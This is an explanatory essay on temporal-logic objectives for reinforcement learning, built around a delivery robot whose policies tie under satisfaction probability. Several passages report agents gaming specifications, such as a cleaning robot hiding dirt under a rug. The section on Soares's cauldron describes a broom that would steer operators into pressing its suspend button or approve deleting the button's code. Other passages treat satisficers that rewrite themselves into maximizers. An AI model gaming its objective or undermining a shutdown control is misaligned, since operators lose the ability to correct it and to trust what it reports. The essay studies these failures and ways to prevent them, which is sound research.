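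In the delivery robot example, Park, Round and Late can all tie again when satisfaction is measured as a margin. If the label s is replaced with the inequality "the distance to the nearest hatch is at most 0.5 cells", the margin is 0.5 at a hatch and −0.5 in the corridor. For GF, the score is the best margin that the robot keeps returning to, which is 0.5 for all three. Time robustness would favour Park, because it rises with the length of an uninterrupted stay at a hatch.

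*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proposes a measure based on averaging over time instead of taking the worst moment. A plain average would distinguish the two robots near the walls, but a long stretch of wide clearance could outweigh a collision, so a positive score would no longer guarantee that the formula holds. For the delivery robot, the average margin is 0.5 for Park, about 0 for Round and about −0.49 for Late, so Park again ranks first.

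### Writing the preference into the formula

Almagor and colleagues also develop a logic in which the grades come from the designer, not from measurements. Propositions remain true or false, but the designer can combine subformulas with any function that maps numbers between 0 and 1 to a number between 0 and 1. Two useful functions are multiplication by a constant and the weighted average φ ⊕_λ ψ, which equals λ times the value of φ plus (1 − λ) times the value of ψ.

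In their example, a client should get a grant immediately and keep it for two steps:

G(request → (grant ⊕_¾ X grant)).

The formula scores 1 if this always happens, 3/4 if every grant is immediate but lasts one step, and 1/4 if grants come a step late. A looser yes-or-no specification might accept all these behaviours, but here the designer has ranked them.

Another formula requires every request to lead to a grant, preferably for two steps, and tests for vacuity with the clause "not (3/4 · G not-request)". If no request ever comes, G not-request has the value 1, so the clause is worth 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 and the conjunction scores at most 1/4. If there is at least one request, the clause is worth 1 and has no effect. The margin gave a higher score to a rule that never applies, and this clause reverses that ordering.

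For the delivery robot, suppose the designer labels the hatches a, b and c and averages GF a, GF b and GF c with equal weights. Park and the shuttle between A and cell 1 each score 1/3, and Round scores 1. Late also scores 1, because the formula still does not measure delay.

A formula of length n in this logic has at most 2ⁿ possible values, but there are infinitely many traces, so some traces always have the same value. Almagor and colleagues also prove that an ordinary LTL formula, possibly much longer, can express that the value reaches a given threshold. Quality functions therefore rank behaviours that LTL could already distinguish.

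An agent that maximizes the expected value may also accept a lower probability of satisfying the formula. In the earlier two-door example, the robot chose the closet because the way there was slightly safer. Going north to the three rooms now scores 0.999, while going south to the closet scores at most 0.333, even if the closet counts as a room. The robot therefore goes north, as the designer would want. But it would still go north if it fell into the pit behind that door 60 per cent of the time, because going north would then score 0.4, which is still more than 0.333.

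### Graded formulas as rewards

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) turns graded formulas into rewards for finite episodes. Propositions have values between 0 and 1, "not" subtracts from 1, and the other operators use minimum and maximum as in STL. A quantitative reward monitor runs alongside the environment and stores the running minimum or maximum of each part of the formula. After every step, the reward is the formula's current value times a weight. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor stops all rewards for the rest of the episode, or gives a fixed penalty instead.

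In one cart-pole task, a cart has to balance a pole and move to position 2. One formula is G balanced, where "balanced" is 1 for an upright pole and falls to 0 at a tilt of 0.209 radians. If the pole tilts by 0.1 radians once, the stored minimum of "balanced" drops to 0.52 and cannot rise again during the episode, so this formula gives the agent no further reason to avoid tilts smaller than 0.1 radians.

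The other formula is FG reach_goal, where "reach_goal" is the cart's position divided by 2. Adalat and Belardinelli do not cap this ratio, although values in their logic should not exceed 1. At position 2.3, the cart would score 1.15, more than at its target. The yes-or-no version is true only within 0.1 of the target. If the code follows the printed definition, the graded reward is higher when the cart overshoots the target than when it stops there.

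On a finite trace, FG φ and GF φ depend only on the last step, so the monitor's reward at each step is the current value of φ. For GF s, this reward is 1 whenever the robot is at a hatch, so it has the same bias towards parking as ordinary discounted reward.

Adalat and Belardinelli tested the monitors in twelve environments: four classic control tasks, two physics simulations and six small grid worlds, three of which test safety. They compared the monitors with Boolean ones, which give reward only when a formula is true, and with hand-written rewards. The agents did not receive the evaluation score, which measures how much of the task they had completed at the end of an episode. The table gives the score averaged over all training episodes, so it reflects learning speed as well as the quality of the final policy.

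| Environment | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor | Difference between the monitors' specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% | Graded propositions, an added speed formula, other weights |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% | Graded propositions |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% | Graded propositions |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% | Graded propositions, an added speed formula |
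| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% | Different formulas, yes-or-no propositions in both |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% | None |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in eleven of the twelve environments, and the hand-written reward was best in nine. The largest gains came in continuous control, where an agent acting at random rarely makes a strict proposition true. In Pendulum, the Boolean monitor counts the pendulum as upright only if the cosine of its angle is exactly 1, which almost never happens. Allowing the Boolean proposition some tolerance would have made the comparison fairer.

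Adalat and Belardinelli expect a quantitative monitor to do at least as well as a Boolean one. In Frozen Lake it does three points worse, but grading can't be the cause, because both monitors use the same formulas and yes-or-no propositions there. Differences of this size in the other environments may therefore also have another cause.

In most of the grid worlds, both monitors used yes-or-no propositions because rewards based on distance could mislead the agent. Straight-line distance ignores obstacles, and in a task about walking along a cliff, the cells next to the drop had some of the highest rewards. A margin depends on the measure the designer supplies, and a poor measure can make learning harder than a yes-or-no verdict does.

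### Margins that only trigger events

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues instead build a reward machine whose transitions depend on STL formulas, where an event can occur when a formula's robustness reaches a threshold β. Because the final robustness is unknown during an episode, the method computes lower and upper bounds on it from the signal so far. Once the lower bound reaches β, a larger margin doesn't trigger the event again or increase its reward. A designer can therefore require a safe distance without rewarding the agent for exceeding it, though they don't compare this with rewarding the margin directly.

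In one test, an agent has to find a key and then open a door, and the reward machine rewards each stage. On a 12-by-12 grid, these agents had an average reward of 0.979 and took 27 steps. Agents trained with the same algorithm but rewarded only for opening the door averaged 0.197 and 926 steps. On a 7-by-7 grid, both groups did equally well. The gain probably comes from rewarding the intermediate stage and not from the margin, because having the key is a yes-or-no fact and the comparison agents had no reward machine.

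A cart-pole task comes closer to the question of trivial behaviour. The cart has to visit region A on the left and then go to region B on the right and stay there. It earns 1 per step for staying upright, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents never left the left side and collected about 800 per episode, while successful ones collected about 3,000. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues then added a formula that describes being stuck:

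F over steps 100 to 200 of G over the next 300 steps (x < 0).

The episode ends when this formula holds. All ten agents trained with it learned the full task. The formula worked because it describes a specific failure, which the designer had to identify first. The distance to region A or B would not have shown that 300 steps on the left were too many.

Their third test trains a simulated car to drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right lane. These goals compete, so the designer balances them by assigning a reward or penalty to each event, such as spending 10 steps outside the right lane. Lowering the value for that event made the trained car more likely to stay in the right lane for a sustained stretch. The formulas specify what counts as being in the right lane, but the designer still has to choose how much keeping to it matters compared with speed.

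## Is the indifference a safety feature or a loophole?

A margin or a running reward gives an agent a reason to keep doing more, but satisfaction probability cannot exceed 1, so an agent that reaches 1 gains nothing by doing more. This limit protects against over-optimization, where an agent pursues a measure so hard that it fails at the goal the measure was meant to represent. But behaviours the designer would dislike also tie for the maximum if they satisfy the formula with probability 1.

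### Computing the correct strategies first

The tie is most useful when the designer uses the remaining freedom for a second criterion. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) do this in two stages in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*. They model a robot and its surroundings as two players who take turns, and they count a strategy as correct only if the formula holds whatever the other player does. This is stricter than satisfying the formula with probability 1. Their method first computes a permissive strategy, which gives a set of allowed actions in each situation instead of a single action. A learner then uses only these actions to maximize a reward that it discovers by trial, such as an operator's ratings. Every choice of allowed actions satisfies the formula, so the reward can express any preference without making the robot break the formula.

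A permissive strategy must include every correct strategy that needs no memory. Wen and colleagues call it maximally permissive if it includes all correct strategies, so that the learner can search the whole set of correct behaviours. Such a strategy always exists for safety rules like "never collide", where any violation shows up after finitely many steps. It doesn't exist for GF s, because a rule that lets the robot wait in the corridor at every step allows it to wait forever, while a rule that limits the wait excludes correct strategies with longer waits.

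In one test, two robots take turns on a grid, and the controlled robot must never share a cell with the other. It earns 1 whenever the two are diagonal to each other, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it can earn at most 10. On a 4-by-4 grid, the learned values were 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 for positions zero, one, two and three steps from a diagonal. No strategy could earn more, so the safety rule did not reduce the learner's reward.

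Another test, on a 3-by-3 grid, also requires the robot to visit one of two corners infinitely often. Wen and colleagues compare a permissive strategy without memory with several that count the moves since the last corner visit and force another visit before the count reaches a limit.

| Counter limit | Learned reward (at most 10) | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| No counter | 5.74 | 10 s |
| 4 | 8.09 | 10 s |
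| 8 | 9.24 | 27 s |
| 14 | 9.70 | 84 s |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 s |

The reward rises with the limit because the robot gains by putting off the errand, as the robot at the charging dock does. Here, though, the designer sets how long the robot can delay, and the errand is always still required.

For the delivery robot, a limit of eight corridor steps between hatch visits would rule out Late and allow Park, the shuttle and Round. An operator who then rewards visits to neglected rooms would get Round, while one who rewards saving energy would get Park. Both would have the same guarantee that GF s holds, but it covers only the formula and depends on an accurate model of the surroundings.

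### Side effects that cost nothing

Without a deliberate second criterion, an agent may satisfy the formula in a way that defeats its purpose. In Osei's (2026) *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, a robot on a 5-by-5 grid has to remove four patches of dirt. It can carry a patch to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a cheap sensor counts a covered cell as clean, so the formula "eventually no cell reads as dirty" would hold either way.

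Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran each on 20 random layouts. The policy that covers the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and never delivered a patch. The intended policy averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 of the 4 patches. A neural network trained on the sensor's reward, on a single fixed layout, then learned to cover the dirt. Its final policy scored 23, used the rug twice and delivered nothing. The two handwritten policies scored almost the same, so the network probably learned to cover partly because covering is easier to discover. It takes one action, which random exploration soon finds, while a delivery takes several in sequence.

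Osei then subtracted a penalty for each use of the rug and for any dirt the robot was still carrying at the end. The new agent also scored 23, never used the rug and delivered two patches. It had trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty alone may not explain the change. The penalty also covers exactly the two ways of cheating that this environment allows, and a designer can only penalize the ways of cheating they have thought of.

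### The cauldron

The protection against excess depends on some policy reaching probability 1. A well-known illustration of what happens otherwise comes from *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a 2017 talk by Nate Soares. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to align advanced AI with its operators' goals. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagines that Mickey writes a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and that the broom looks for the action with the highest expected score. This expected score is the probability of satisfying "the cauldron is full".

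A broom that maximizes the probability of a full cauldron keeps fetching water even when it is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full. It earns nothing extra for each pail, but another pail makes it slightly surer, because the cauldron might leak, or "full" might mean a little above the brim.

Soares's list of Mickey's own values also includes −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 if someone dies. Suppose the extra pails raise the probability of a full cauldron from 0.999 to 0.9995. That gain is worth 0.0005 to Mickey, so he would want the pails only if the risk of a flood were below 1 in 20,000. The broom would add them even if a flood were certain. The delivery robot made the same kind of choice when it went to the closet for an extra 0.0005 in probability.

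How far the example carries over depends on the agent's model of the world. If the model contains no leaks and one pail is certain to fill the cauldron, further pails don't raise the probability of success. The delivery robot's building was like this until each move had a one-in-a-million chance of jamming the robot. A more accurate model can therefore make behaviour worse, because it gives the agent small risks to eliminate. But the agent may still cause the flood without such risks, because if one pail and fifty pails are both certain to fill the cauldron, the objective ranks them equally.

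Soares also describes an attempt to use indifference as a safety device. Suppose operators can suspend the broom with a button. The score is now 1 if the cauldron is full while the button is off, or if the broom is suspended while the button is on. If the broom can fill the cauldron with probability 0.99 and suspend itself with probability 0.999, it does better by getting someone to press the button. To remove this incentive, the designer can add the difference between the two best attainable values, 0.99 − 0.999 = −0.009, to the suspension score. Both outcomes are then worth 0.99, and the broom gains nothing by influencing the button.

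The broom also loses nothing if the button stops working. Soares points out that the corrected score is equivalent to setting the probability of a button press to zero, so the broom would approve a software update that deleted the button's code as unused. He wanted a method that lets operators switch between the goals, gives the system no reason to control the switch, and gives it a reason to keep the switch working. In 2017 he knew of no method that did all three.

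### Accepting any policy above a threshold

Since the trouble comes from maximizing the last fraction of a per cent of satisfaction probability, a designer could instead accept any policy whose probability reaches some threshold. This enlarges the set of tied policies. With a threshold of 0.99, the robot no longer has to choose the closet, because going north to serve the three rooms succeeds with probability 0.999. In the building where moves can jam, Round still falls below the threshold, because its satisfaction probability is 0. But the robot could make about 10,050 moves, or roughly 1,250 tours of the rooms, then park and still satisfy GF s with probability 0.99.

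The threshold doesn't make the robot do any of this, since Park and the flood both still pass. It removes the pressure towards extreme policies without excluding them.

A reader's comment on Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives an everyday version. Suppose a school pays teachers by their students' test scores. Teaching to the test raises scores but harms learning. If the school pays for passing a fixed mark instead, good teachers who care about learning can expect to pass without teaching to the test, but weaker teachers still do it to raise their chance of passing. Carey replies that the teachers might all exploit the test as far as they can, in which case nothing limits the gap between scores and learning.

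Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that satisficers, agents that stop at "good enough", are about as dangerous as maximizers. His satisficer aims only for an expected score that reaches a target. A maximizer, which always picks the option with the highest expected score, does at least as well as an agent that sometimes doesn't. So if a satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer is a simple way to reach its target, and may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

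Replies to the post question whether a satisficer would "want" to become a maximizer. One reader points out that a satisficer is indifferent between options that reach its target, so it needs a tie-breaker to choose. Becoming a maximizer is then one acceptable option among many, and the argument gives no reason to expect it unless the satisficer would otherwise miss its target or finds the change easier. Another reader distinguishes an agent that caps its expected number of paperclips at 9 from one that caps the number of paperclips before taking the expectation. The first accepts a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expectation is 10, while the second rejects the gamble. Satisfaction probability already has the second kind of cap, since no run scores more than 1. However, a threshold on that probability is still a target of the kind Armstrong describes.

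A third reply gives a case where a satisficer does have a reason to change, using a game show with prizes of 8, 9 and 10 paperclips. The same example works with probabilities. Suppose a robot's target is a 0.9 probability of success. Half the time the lift is broken, and the only remaining route succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise the robot first reaches a route that succeeds with probability 0.9 and, if it skips it, then reaches one that always succeeds.

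- If the robot takes the first route that reaches 0.9, its overall probability is ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0.9 = 0.85, which misses the target.
- If it holds out for the best route, its overall probability is ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 1 = 0.9.

Armstrong added the game-show example to his post. Other readers answered that the robot needn't rewrite itself if it compares whole strategies in advance. In this example, it then behaves like a maximizer only because nothing short of maximizing reaches the target. Where several strategies reach it, the original tie-breaking rule still applies. A designer who uses a threshold should therefore apply it to the whole policy, and still has to specify how to choose among the policies that pass.

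### Sampling from trusted behaviour

Quantilization fills this gap with a distribution of behaviour that the designer already trusts, such as what human operators usually do. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A q-quantilizer ranks the options by expected score, keeps the best fraction q of the trusted distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. With q = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as q shrinks it comes closer to maximizing.

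Its guarantee follows in one step. Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the trusted distribution and c(a) ≥ 0 its cost, which the designer may never have written down. A q-quantilizer chooses a with probability at most D(a)/q, so

expected cost ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · (expected cost of the trusted distribution).

If the trusted distribution has an expected cost of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most 0.1. With q = 0.1, the limit is 0.01. The same bound partly answers Armstrong's worry. If operators would build a maximizer once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000.

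A maximizer has no such limit, because it puts all its probability on one option, which the operators may almost never choose. Carey notes that the same is true if the designer adds a bonus for resembling the operators and maximizes the sum, since this agent also tends to settle on a single option.

Ties change how a quantilizer behaves. Suppose operators drive the delivery robot by hand. They follow Round in 80 per cent of runs and Late in 10 per cent, stop permanently in the corridor in 9.9 per cent, and park at one hatch in 0.1 per cent. If parking has a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, the operators' expected cost is 0.001. Every run except those that stop in the corridor satisfies GF s, so 90.1 per cent of the distribution ties for the highest score, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has to select 1 per cent of the distribution from these tied runs.

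| How the quantilizer orders tied runs | Round | Late | Park | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.8% | 11.1% | 0.1% | 0.0011 |
| Lowest energy first | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.1 |

If tied runs are ordered at random, the quantilizer imitates the operators on their successful runs, and its cost stays far below the limit of 0.1. If the designer instead ranks tied runs by energy, and standing still uses less than moving, the best one per cent consists of all the parked runs and some of the runs like Late. The cost then equals the limit. Carey notes more generally that imitation is best when the score is completely flat, because departing from the trusted behaviour adds risk and cannot improve the score.

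Quantilization needs a good trusted distribution to start from, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor 1/q in the guarantee multiplies with each separate choice, so with q = 0.5 and 20 choices it becomes 2²⁰, or about a million. A robot with an endless task would have to choose its whole policy once, from a trusted distribution over policies. The guarantee also limits only the expected cost. Carey shows that if hidden gains can be as large as hidden losses, departing from the operators' behaviour may forfeit those gains, and only imitation keeps a guarantee on the total.

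### When the objective merges distinctions and when it reverses them

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is safe to optimize a proxy, a measure that stands in for what the designer wants. Let U(π) be the designer's true value for a policy π and P(π) its value under the proxy.

- The pair is **hackable** if some policies π and π′ have U(π) < U(π′) but P(π) > P(π′). The proxy then reverses a preference.
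- P is a **simplification** of U if U(π) < U(π′) always implies P(π) ≤ P(π′), policies with equal U always have equal P, and at least two policies with different U have the same P. The proxy merges some distinctions and reverses none.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. In this house, the designer can safely leave rooms out as long as their combined value is no greater than that of any room the proxy includes.

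Skalse and colleagues define both terms for reward functions, but the definitions use only the values of policies, so they apply to satisfaction probability too. Suppose a robot's policy is to follow Round, Late or Park or to idle in the corridor, and that the designer values these at 3, 2, 1 and 0. For GF s, their satisfaction probabilities are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so P is a simplification of U. In general, this holds if the designer prefers some satisfying policies to others and two assumptions are true:

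- every policy under consideration is certain to satisfy the formula or certain to fail;
- the designer prefers every satisfying policy to every failing one.

The second assumption fails when the robot's behaviour has side effects. If a robot reaches the hatches by ramming people out of the way, the designer would rather it had idled, but P is higher for ramming than for idling. The first assumption fails when the options carry different risks. In the example with two doors, going north and following Round is worth 0.999 · 3 = 2.997 to the designer and going south to park is worth 0.9995, but P is higher for going south.

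Randomness in the policy has the same effect. Suppose the robot chooses at random at the start, following Round with probability 0.999 and idling otherwise. The designer values this policy at 2.997 and Park at 1, but Park has the higher satisfaction probability, 1 against 0.999. The reversal persists however close the probability of Round gets to 1, so considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for ordinary rewards in finite environments. If two rewards each distinguish some policies, then over all policies, including random ones, the pair is either hackable or ranks all policies in the same order.

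Restricting the policies can avoid this. Skalse and colleagues show that for any reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is another reward that is neither hackable with respect to the first nor equivalent to it. But ordinary rewards still can't always tie some policies without tying others. In one two-state environment with four deterministic policies, any reward that ties three of them ties all four. The formula "the agent is at some point in the same state twice in a row" ties only three. Those three always satisfy it, and the fourth never does because it alternates between the states.

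An agent trained on a hackable objective won't necessarily hack it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since a single reversed pair of policies makes an objective hackable, even if no learner would ever meet that pair. With satisfaction probability, however, training leads toward the reversals. An optimizer that improves from 0.999 to 1 may move from a mostly good policy to Park.

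Inside the tied set, P reverses no preferences. Adding a tie-breaker gives the agent guidance there but can introduce reversals. The table shows two tie-breakers, each added to the satisfaction probability with a weight of 0.01. One subtracts the average energy per step, using the earlier values of 1 for a move and 0.1 for standing still. The other adds the number of rooms the robot keeps serving.

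| Policy | Designer's value | P | P minus energy | P plus rooms served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 3 | 1 | 0.990 | 1.03 |
| Late | 2 | 1 | 0.9988 | 1.03 |
| Park | 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 1.01 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | −0.001 | 0 |

Adding the energy term reverses the designer's ranking of the three satisfying policies, which makes the simplification hackable. Any positive weight on the term gives the same reversed order, and so does a lexicographic objective. Discounting every step also reverses the designer's preference for Round over Park. An accident of training, such as the order in which a program lists the actions, doesn't make the objective hackable because it leaves the objective unchanged, but it can still select Park.

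P remains a simplification even with the bonus for rooms served. The designer cares about both rooms served and delay, but the bonus measures only rooms served. It therefore separates Park from Round and Late and leaves those two tied.

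## How can a designer say more of what is wanted?

A designer who would reject Park can change the formula to exclude it, add a second criterion, or choose among several trained policies. A formula can forbid Park's neglect of two rooms outright, but Late's slowness is a matter of degree.

### Formula first, tie-breaker second

Suppose the designer gives the hatches separate labels a, b and c, and replaces GF s with

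GF a ∧ GF b ∧ GF c.

Park and the shuttle between A and cell 1 now satisfy the formula with probability 0. Round and Late still tie at probability 1. An automaton for this formula can wait for a, then b, then c, accept, and start again. Its state also provides the memory that Round lacked under GF s. In cell 1, the robot turns left if the automaton is waiting for a, and right otherwise.

The designer can now break the remaining tie by discounting every step, which gives shorter cycles higher returns. The table gives the returns at γ = 0.99, counted from the first accepting visit.

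| Policy | GF s | GF a ∧ GF b ∧ GF c |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 100 | 0 |
| Shuttle | 50.3 | 0 |
| Round | 50.3 | 12.9 |
| Late | 1.58 | 1.02 |

Round accepts once every 8 steps, the length of the shortest possible tour, and Late accepts once every 400. The discount that selected Park under the old formula therefore selects Round under the new one. Discounting can still favour a quicker tour over a more reliable one, and a designer who can't accept that should make speed the second goal of a lexicographic objective.

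The tie-breaker has to penalize the fault that remains. With the earlier energy figures, minimizing average energy per step would still favour Late. Minimizing energy per completed tour works better, since Round uses 8 and Late uses 47.2. Late uses more because it waits for 392 steps in each tour.

The choice of automaton also matters. Another correct automaton for the same formula accepts once the robot has visited all three hatches in any order, then clears its record. If the robot completes a set at C and stays there one more step, C counts towards the next set, and the robot needs only four more steps to reach A through B. It accepts every 5 steps and earns 20.4, while Round still accepts every 8 and earns 12.9. But the pausing robot takes 10 steps to go from one end to the other and back, so the end rooms go slightly longer between visits than under Round.

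### What a stronger formula costs

The designer could also add a speed requirement to the formula: at every step, the robot must visit each hatch either now or within the next seven steps. LTL can express this with nested X operators. In this building, only a robot that keeps to the eight-step loop satisfies this requirement.

Suppose that a move fails once in a million times and leaves the robot where it was. One such slip breaks the deadline, and the robot is certain to slip eventually, so every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0 and idling ties with Round again. A looser deadline only delays the violation, because a long enough series of slips will also happen eventually. These slips don't affect the three-room formula without deadlines. But if the rare failure jams the robot for good, even that formula has probability 0 under every policy, while GF s does not.

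Stronger formulas also make rewards rarer. A robot that starts in cell 1 and picks its actions at random takes 1.5 steps on average to reach some hatch. It takes 37 steps on average to visit A, then B, then C, and then completes a tour about once every 52 steps. The three-room automaton needs only four states, but Gómez Ruiz and colleagues note that translating temporal logic into reward machines typically produces large automata, which can make the original task hard to recognize.

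*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current methods handle harder formulas. The benchmark has 19 variants of environments with letters, coloured zones or a robot arm, and the paper compares five methods that train one agent to follow many formulas. On finite tasks in the zones, DeepLTL's success rate fell from 84 per cent with familiar formulas to 71 per cent with unfamiliar ones, and LTL2Action's fell from 58 to 4 per cent. The unfamiliar tasks also took about twice as many steps, so the drop reflects both novelty and length.

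Guo and colleagues tested three of the methods on infinite tasks whose formulas require an agent to keep returning to certain places, or to stay in one region, while avoiding others. The table gives the share of runs that entered a forbidden place.

| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters: visit five infinitely often, avoid six | 56% | 37% | 3% |
| Zones: visit two infinitely often, avoid two | 46% | 34% | 4% |
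| Zones: settle in one, avoid three | 23% | 17% | 4% |
| Robot arm: visit two infinitely often, avoid two | 25% | 6% | 0% |

GenZ-LTL, from the same research group as the benchmark, gives the agent one subgoal at a time and treats avoidance as a hard constraint. The other two methods use a threshold to decide when a subgoal is too risky, and a threshold that works well for one formula may not suit another. So a designer who adds clauses to exclude trivial behaviour may get an agent that breaks some of those clauses.

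For infinite tasks, the benchmark reports violations and accepting visits but no success rate. In the zones environment, DeepLTL averaged 45 accepting visits when it had to visit two regions repeatedly and 7,039 when it had to reach one region and stay there. The second figure is higher because every step the robot stays in the region counts as an accepting visit.

### How people misread formulas

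The designer also has to write the stronger formula correctly. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students in a logic course and researchers who had used LTL to translate between English and LTL. When translating from English to LTL, the students got 47 per cent of their answers wrong in each of two rounds, and the researchers got 28 per cent wrong. Translating from LTL to English was easier, with error rates between 15 and 24 per cent.

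The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out a G. For example, "whenever a parcel is waiting, the robot eventually delivers it" is G(waiting → F delivered). Without the G, the formula applies only to the first step, so if no parcel is waiting then, the robot never has to deliver anything. In the larger student round, errors with G and other answers that constrained too little made up half of all the errors Greenman and colleagues recorded. Mistakes in writing therefore often produce weak formulas that trivial behaviour can satisfy.

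Checking a specification may not reveal its mistakes. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic. The participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

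The 62 participants did well on valid specifications, but when a specification allowed losing plans, they were wrong more often than right. Rewriting the formula as English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but participants were about as confident when wrong as when right. Most had little training in formal methods, so professional verifiers might do better. Still, Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that described temporal logic as interpretable to humans, and none had tested this on anyone but its authors.

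Language models can draft formulas too, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that they make errors and need careful human supervision.

### Asking about runs instead of formulas

It may be easier to judge a run than a formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a learner that asks a person only whether particular finite runs are acceptable. The learner keeps every formula up to a certain size that is consistent with the answers so far, picks two that classify some run differently, and asks about that run. Either answer rules out at least one formula.

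In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. The learner currently guesses that every pickup is eventually followed by a delivery. It asks the user about the run "pickup, pickup, deliver", which this guess allows. The user rejects the run, and the learner drops the guess.

With a simulated teacher, the learner found a formula equivalent to the right one for all 36 targets. It needed about 16 answers on average when runs could be any sequence of events, and about 12 when runs had to be possible in a given environment. Hints such as "something required is missing" reduced the number of answers by up to 16 per cent. Wrong hints did no harm when the learner used them only to decide which formulas to compare first, but success fell as low as 54 per cent when it used them to narrow the search. A study with human users is still to come.

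The method would help with Park, because the designer would reject a run that never leaves hatch A. But the three-room formula has eleven parts, and the largest targets Roy and Huang tested have seven, such as GF a ∧ GF b. One search of formulas with up to nine parts already took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The runs are also finite, and GF a and FG a are equivalent on any non-empty finite run, so the learner cannot find out from the designer's answers whether the robot should keep returning to A or stay there.

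Other methods infer a formula from a fixed set of examples, such as demonstrations. If all the examples are good runs, the formula "true" fits them perfectly, so the learner also needs a preference for formulas that exclude more runs.

Yes-or-no answers also can't rank Round above Late unless the designer rejects Late, which again means choosing a cut-off. When runs differ by degree, a person can compare two of them and say which is better, and a learner can fit a reward to many such comparisons. Researchers have used this method to train a simulated robot to do backflips, which people can easily recognize but are hard to describe in code.

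### Automatic refinement

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which strengthens a specification without asking anyone. It works on finite tasks written in SpectRL, a language for combining goals of the form "reach this region while staying within that one". AutoSpec represents the task as a graph in which each edge is one such goal. If the policy for an edge succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, it tries four changes in turn:

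- shrink the target to the part the agent has reached, and exclude areas where it has failed;
- add a waypoint halfway along successful routes;
- keep only the starting positions from which the agent tends to succeed;
- add a route through another region already in the task.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies AutoSpec's refined specification also satisfies the original. In tests that isolated one problem at a time, the success rate rose from 15 to 85 per cent when the target region contained a trap, from 30 to 75 per cent when the short route ran through a dangerous passage, and from 20 to 90 per cent on a long route that needed a waypoint. In randomly generated worlds of 100 rooms, it rose from about 20 to about 60 per cent, and training took 390 seconds instead of 240. With a learner that spread its exploration too thinly, AutoSpec could not refine the specification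 because it had no successful runs to work from.

AutoSpec therefore repairs formulas that are hard to learn, not ones that are too weak, because it changes an edge only if the agent fails on it too often. An agent that meets a weak goal every time, as Park does, never triggers a change. On a difficult edge, the first change might even require trivial behaviour. If the target were "any hatch" and the agent's few successes had all been at A, AutoSpec would shrink the target to A.

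### What LTL cannot state

Some intentions can't be expressed in LTL. A designer might want the robot to spend at least a third of its time at B in the long run. To check this, an automaton with finitely many states would have to track how far the robot is ahead of or behind that share, which can grow without limit. A formula can require a visit to B at least once in every three steps, which guarantees the share, but it also rules out a robot that alternates between an hour at B and two hours serving the other rooms.

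Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They compare whole rankings, not just the best policies, because a learner that can't reach the best policy still needs to know which of the others are better. They prove that LTL and long-run average reward can each express a task that the other can't. For example, average reward can measure time at B, but it can't enforce a single required visit, as the petrol station example showed. They also suspect that current techniques can't optimize any of the most expressive objectives in general.

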